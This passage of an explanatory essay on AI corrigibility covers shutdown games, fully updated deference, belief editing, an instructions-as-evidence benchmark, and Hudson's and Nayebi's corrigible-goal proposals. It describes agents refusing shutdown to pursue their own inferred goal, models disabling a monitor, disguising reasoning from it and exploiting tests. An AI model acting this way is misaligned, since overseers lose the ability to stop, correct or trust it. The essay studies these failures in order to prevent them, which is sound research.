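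That remedy fails if the agent's design rules out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents of this kind; CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal version of the assistance game. These agents have an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if it gives them information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructed cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove that incentive. For example, suppose the server agent's designers allowed for the user wanting space freed quickly or wanting it freed cheaply, but not for the user wanting to keep the files. Deleting the archive looks good in both cases, and Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a possibility that starts at zero, so when the user shouts "stop", the agent can only conclude that the user has made a mistake.

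Giving the overseer more information doesn't always make an agent more willing to defer either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a version of the game by Garber and colleagues in which the human and the agent see different things. In that version, telling the human more can make the agent less willing to wait, because its decision to wait also conveys information. A design that exposes assumptions would therefore be safer if the agent's deference didn't depend on how useful it expects waiting to be.

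### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. The advantage of deferring over acting is 10(1 − p − e), where p is the agent's confidence and e is the overseer's error rate. If the overseer makes a mistake 1% of the time, an agent that is more than 99% sure will act without permission. More generally, an uncertain agent may let people correct it only until it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

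*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, when in fact they want none of these. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The agent could take this as evidence against blue and let itself be switched off, because people are more likely than it is to pursue what they want. But it could also refuse to shut down, find out which remaining possibility is right, and carry it out. The agent would judge this to be better than shutting down.

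Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, replied that an agent becomes certain of such a bad goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. An agent that considered a broad set of possible goals would act cautiously and ask permission while it could still learn. He added that a small error might be tolerable, because an agent whose final goal gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still do much better for them than they could do unaided. Russell also argued that refusing shutdown and continuing to observe is either harmless or something else the agent has a reason to ask about.

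Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't need to be certain to stop learning. It stops when gathering more evidence no longer seems worthwhile, and it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also thinks that any rule people now know how to write for inferring human values would end up far from the truth. Even a perfect rule would produce an agent that no one needed to correct, which is different from one that accepts correction.

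The disagreement is over whether the agent can reach a wrong conclusion about people's wishes that no further evidence would change. Carey's result shows that programming errors can produce agents that ignore a shutdown command, but not how likely such errors are. Exposing assumptions may help before the agent has settled on an answer, since a person could notice that "the user wants to keep the files" isn't among the possibilities it is considering. But to fix that, the person would have to change how the agent forms beliefs about people's wishes, and an agent confident in its method might resist this as it would resist a new goal.

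Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, proposes an agent that avoids this calculation. It acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference that it turn off when told to, so it doesn't need to treat the command as evidence about what would be best in the long run. Christiano argues that an agent can predict that people want the off button to work, or don't want it to lie to them, well before it understands human values in detail. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that considers leaving an assumption off its list because the user would object to the plan. Christiano concedes that such a learned tendency could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

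### Accepting any edit to its beliefs

An overseer might want the final word on an agent's beliefs too. Hase and colleagues use the term "complete corrigibility" for a model that accepts any edit to its beliefs, however much the edit conflicts with its existing ones. One reason to want this is to test whether a method for editing beliefs works in the hardest cases. Their example is an edit that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese. Nobody can say what else the model should then believe. The Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or they might never have landed.

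Complete corrigibility also conflicts with keeping beliefs true. An agent that accepts everything its overseer tells it can only be as accurate as its overseer. Suppose a restore test failed this morning, so the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the archive folder has no usable backup. The user, who is right about such things 90% of the time, says there is one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is none falls to 68%, and the agent should still copy the folder before deleting it. A completely corrigible agent would accept the user's claim and delete the folder without copying it, which would lose 679 minutes on average instead of 30.

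Training a model for accuracy makes it less corrigible in this sense. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people can persuade chatbots trained to give true answers to accept some false claims but not others. Some resistance is useful because users and attackers will tell an agent false things. But the model may also keep a false belief after a correct edit.

The overseer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping final authority over the agent's actions but not its beliefs. The agent can reply, "I still think there is a backup, but I won't delete the folder." This protects the files without requiring the agent to believe something it has good evidence against, and the disagreement stays visible for someone to resolve.

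### When the user's request is itself an assumption

A request to an agent is partly an order and partly evidence of what the user needs. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that the timed-out payments have usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly as told will charge customers twice.

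Stated requirements are those in the user's instruction, true requirements are what the task needs, and inferred requirements are the agent's current estimate of the true ones. In the case of the duplicate charges, the user's belief is false too. Asking "What do you want?" wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know about the charges either. The agent has to find them in the logs and tell the user about them.

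To measure how well agents do this, Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five true requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The initial instruction never covered more than two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. A language model played the user and revised the request after seeing the consequences of any failure. The researchers prompted the agents to treat instructions as evidence and to inspect the project.

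| Model | Succeeded with full requirements | First attempt with partial instruction | By fourth attempt, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |

Across the eight strongest models, success fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction was incomplete. Agents that received the opposite prompt, to treat the instruction as the complete specification, met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer of the requirements on the first attempt. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested, partly because the agents often stopped exploring too early.

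Feedback helped mainly with the problem the user reported. After the first attempt, the strongest models fixed 37% to 59% of reported requirements by the next attempt, but they met at most 18% of unstated requirements before the user reported them. They often fixed the case the user mentioned but missed the rule behind it. For example, if the user says "order 12 was charged twice", the agent may fix that order without ensuring that every order is charged only once. A user who knows the rule should therefore state it in the correction.

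In 72 of the 100 failed runs examined, the main problem was how the agent handled evidence about the requirements. In 21, the agent made no change even after running a test that printed the violation. In 10, it followed the owner's mistaken belief although records contradicted that belief. The tasks were designed to make the evidence available, but a real project may not contain it.

If an agent's standing goal is to produce what the user needs, correcting the requirements it has inferred changes its beliefs, not that goal. For example, it could tell a shop owner, "In the logs, timed-out payments usually went through, so I'm assuming each order has to be checked before it's charged again." The owner can then dispute the evidence or the requirement.

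However, treating instructions as evidence becomes dangerous when the instruction is to stop. An agent that treats "don't touch the payment system" as only a clue to the owner's wishes can decide that it knows better. This is the problem of fully updated deference on a small scale. An agent may question what result a request is meant to achieve, but it should obey a stop command or a refusal of permission even when it thinks the person is mistaken.

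### Recent proposals for corrigible goals

#### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused the change

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes. The method has three steps:

1. Give the agent an option to refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
2. For each action, predict how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused updates.
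3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it chose to accept updates.

In symbols, the new reward is:

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Here Q is the predicted long-term result under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. The agent tries to maximise only this immediate reward, which being changed later does not reduce.

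In Hudson's example, an agent walks through a grid to a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose going directly and refusing shutdown is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and going directly while accepting shutdown is worth 5 because the agent may not arrive. The new rewards for accepting shutdown add a bonus of 0.1 to the first two values, giving 10.1 for the direct route and 9.1 for the detour. The agent therefore goes directly to the target and lets people stop it.

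Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, an agent with the new goal performs as well as one with the original until someone requests an update. In the experiment with coding tests, describing the transformed goal in the prompt cut the rate at which models disabled the monitor from 73% to 1%, and the rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of runs, so they were pursuing the same bad goal, but they rarely tried to prevent the monitor from shutting them down.

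Hudson notes that an agent can do damage before anyone asks it to stop, and that the proposal does not strictly discourage an action that blocks updates with no downside. An extended version passes corrigibility on to new agents, but assumes that designers know which actions create incorrigible agents. The language-model test used prompts and did not train the models on the new goal.

The method also relies on the agent having accurate beliefs. If the agent predicts that its option to refuse is unreliable, pressing the button looks useful to it again. The transformation also removes a reason to hide assumptions but doesn't reward the agent for volunteering them.

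#### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi replaces the single goal with five scores, in order of priority:

1. The agent waits for human approval.
2. It keeps the off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids large or irreversible effects.
5. It does its task.

Each score has a weight large enough that gains on lower-ranked scores can't make up for a violation. For example, if task scores range from −10 to 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. A false statement changes the truthfulness score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 44 points, while the agent could gain at most 41 from the two scores below it.

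Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this total meets the shutdown conditions exactly in a one-round game. Over several rounds, when the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the proof gives an upper limit on the chance of a violation. This limit grows with the errors in learning and planning. The human also benefits on average if shutting down is safe and the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action is expected to do more harm than good.

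Another proof shows that no agent that maximises a single discounted stream of reward can satisfy the five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. This result does not apply to Hudson's agents, because they give no weight to future reward. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. A program can, however, check for violations over a fixed number of steps.

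The truthfulness score gives an agent no incentive to expose its assumptions. The score is +1 if every statement the agent makes is true, so an agent that makes no statements gets full marks. An honest mistake counts the same as a lie. If the agent is 95% sure that archive has a backup, saying "archive has a backup" earns 0.9 on average, while silence earns 1. The agent could safely report what it has observed, such as "I found no backup record", but that would earn no more than silence. A separate reward for reporting unconfirmed premises would address this problem better than a heavier penalty for falsehood.

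The guarantee of human benefit also puts a heavy burden on the overseer, who has to judge every action because the agent always waits for approval when it can. In the earlier review studies, people missed many errors even when they had time to look for them. Nayebi suggests ways to build each score into current language models but reports no experiments with them.

### Failures each kind of correction can repair

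The table assumes that the overseer's correction reaches the agent before it acts.

| Failure | Correcting a belief | Changing the goal or stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly thinks archive has a backup | Repairs the plan if the agent uses the fact | A stop saves the files but leaves the false belief in place |
| The agent misunderstands what the user wants | Works if it aims to serve the user and can consider the right answer | Works if the user can describe the intended result |
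| The agent values free space above the files | Does not help, and may make the agent more effective | Necessary |
| The agent hides a premise | Impossible until someone discovers the premise | A stop works if the overseer has another reason for concern |
| The agent wrongly thinks its overseer is unreliable | May restore deference if the agent accepts the evidence | Works if obedience does not depend on that belief |
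| The user is mistaken about the facts | The agent or a colleague has to correct the user | Obedience carries out the user's mistake |

An overseer often can't tell at first whether an agent has a false belief or the wrong goal. If the server agent is about to delete the archive folder, the user should stop it and then tell it that there is no backup. An agent with the right goal will propose making a copy. If the agent accepts the fact but still proposes deletion, it may have the wrong goal or be failing to act on what it knows, and the user should keep the folder locked while the developer finds out which.
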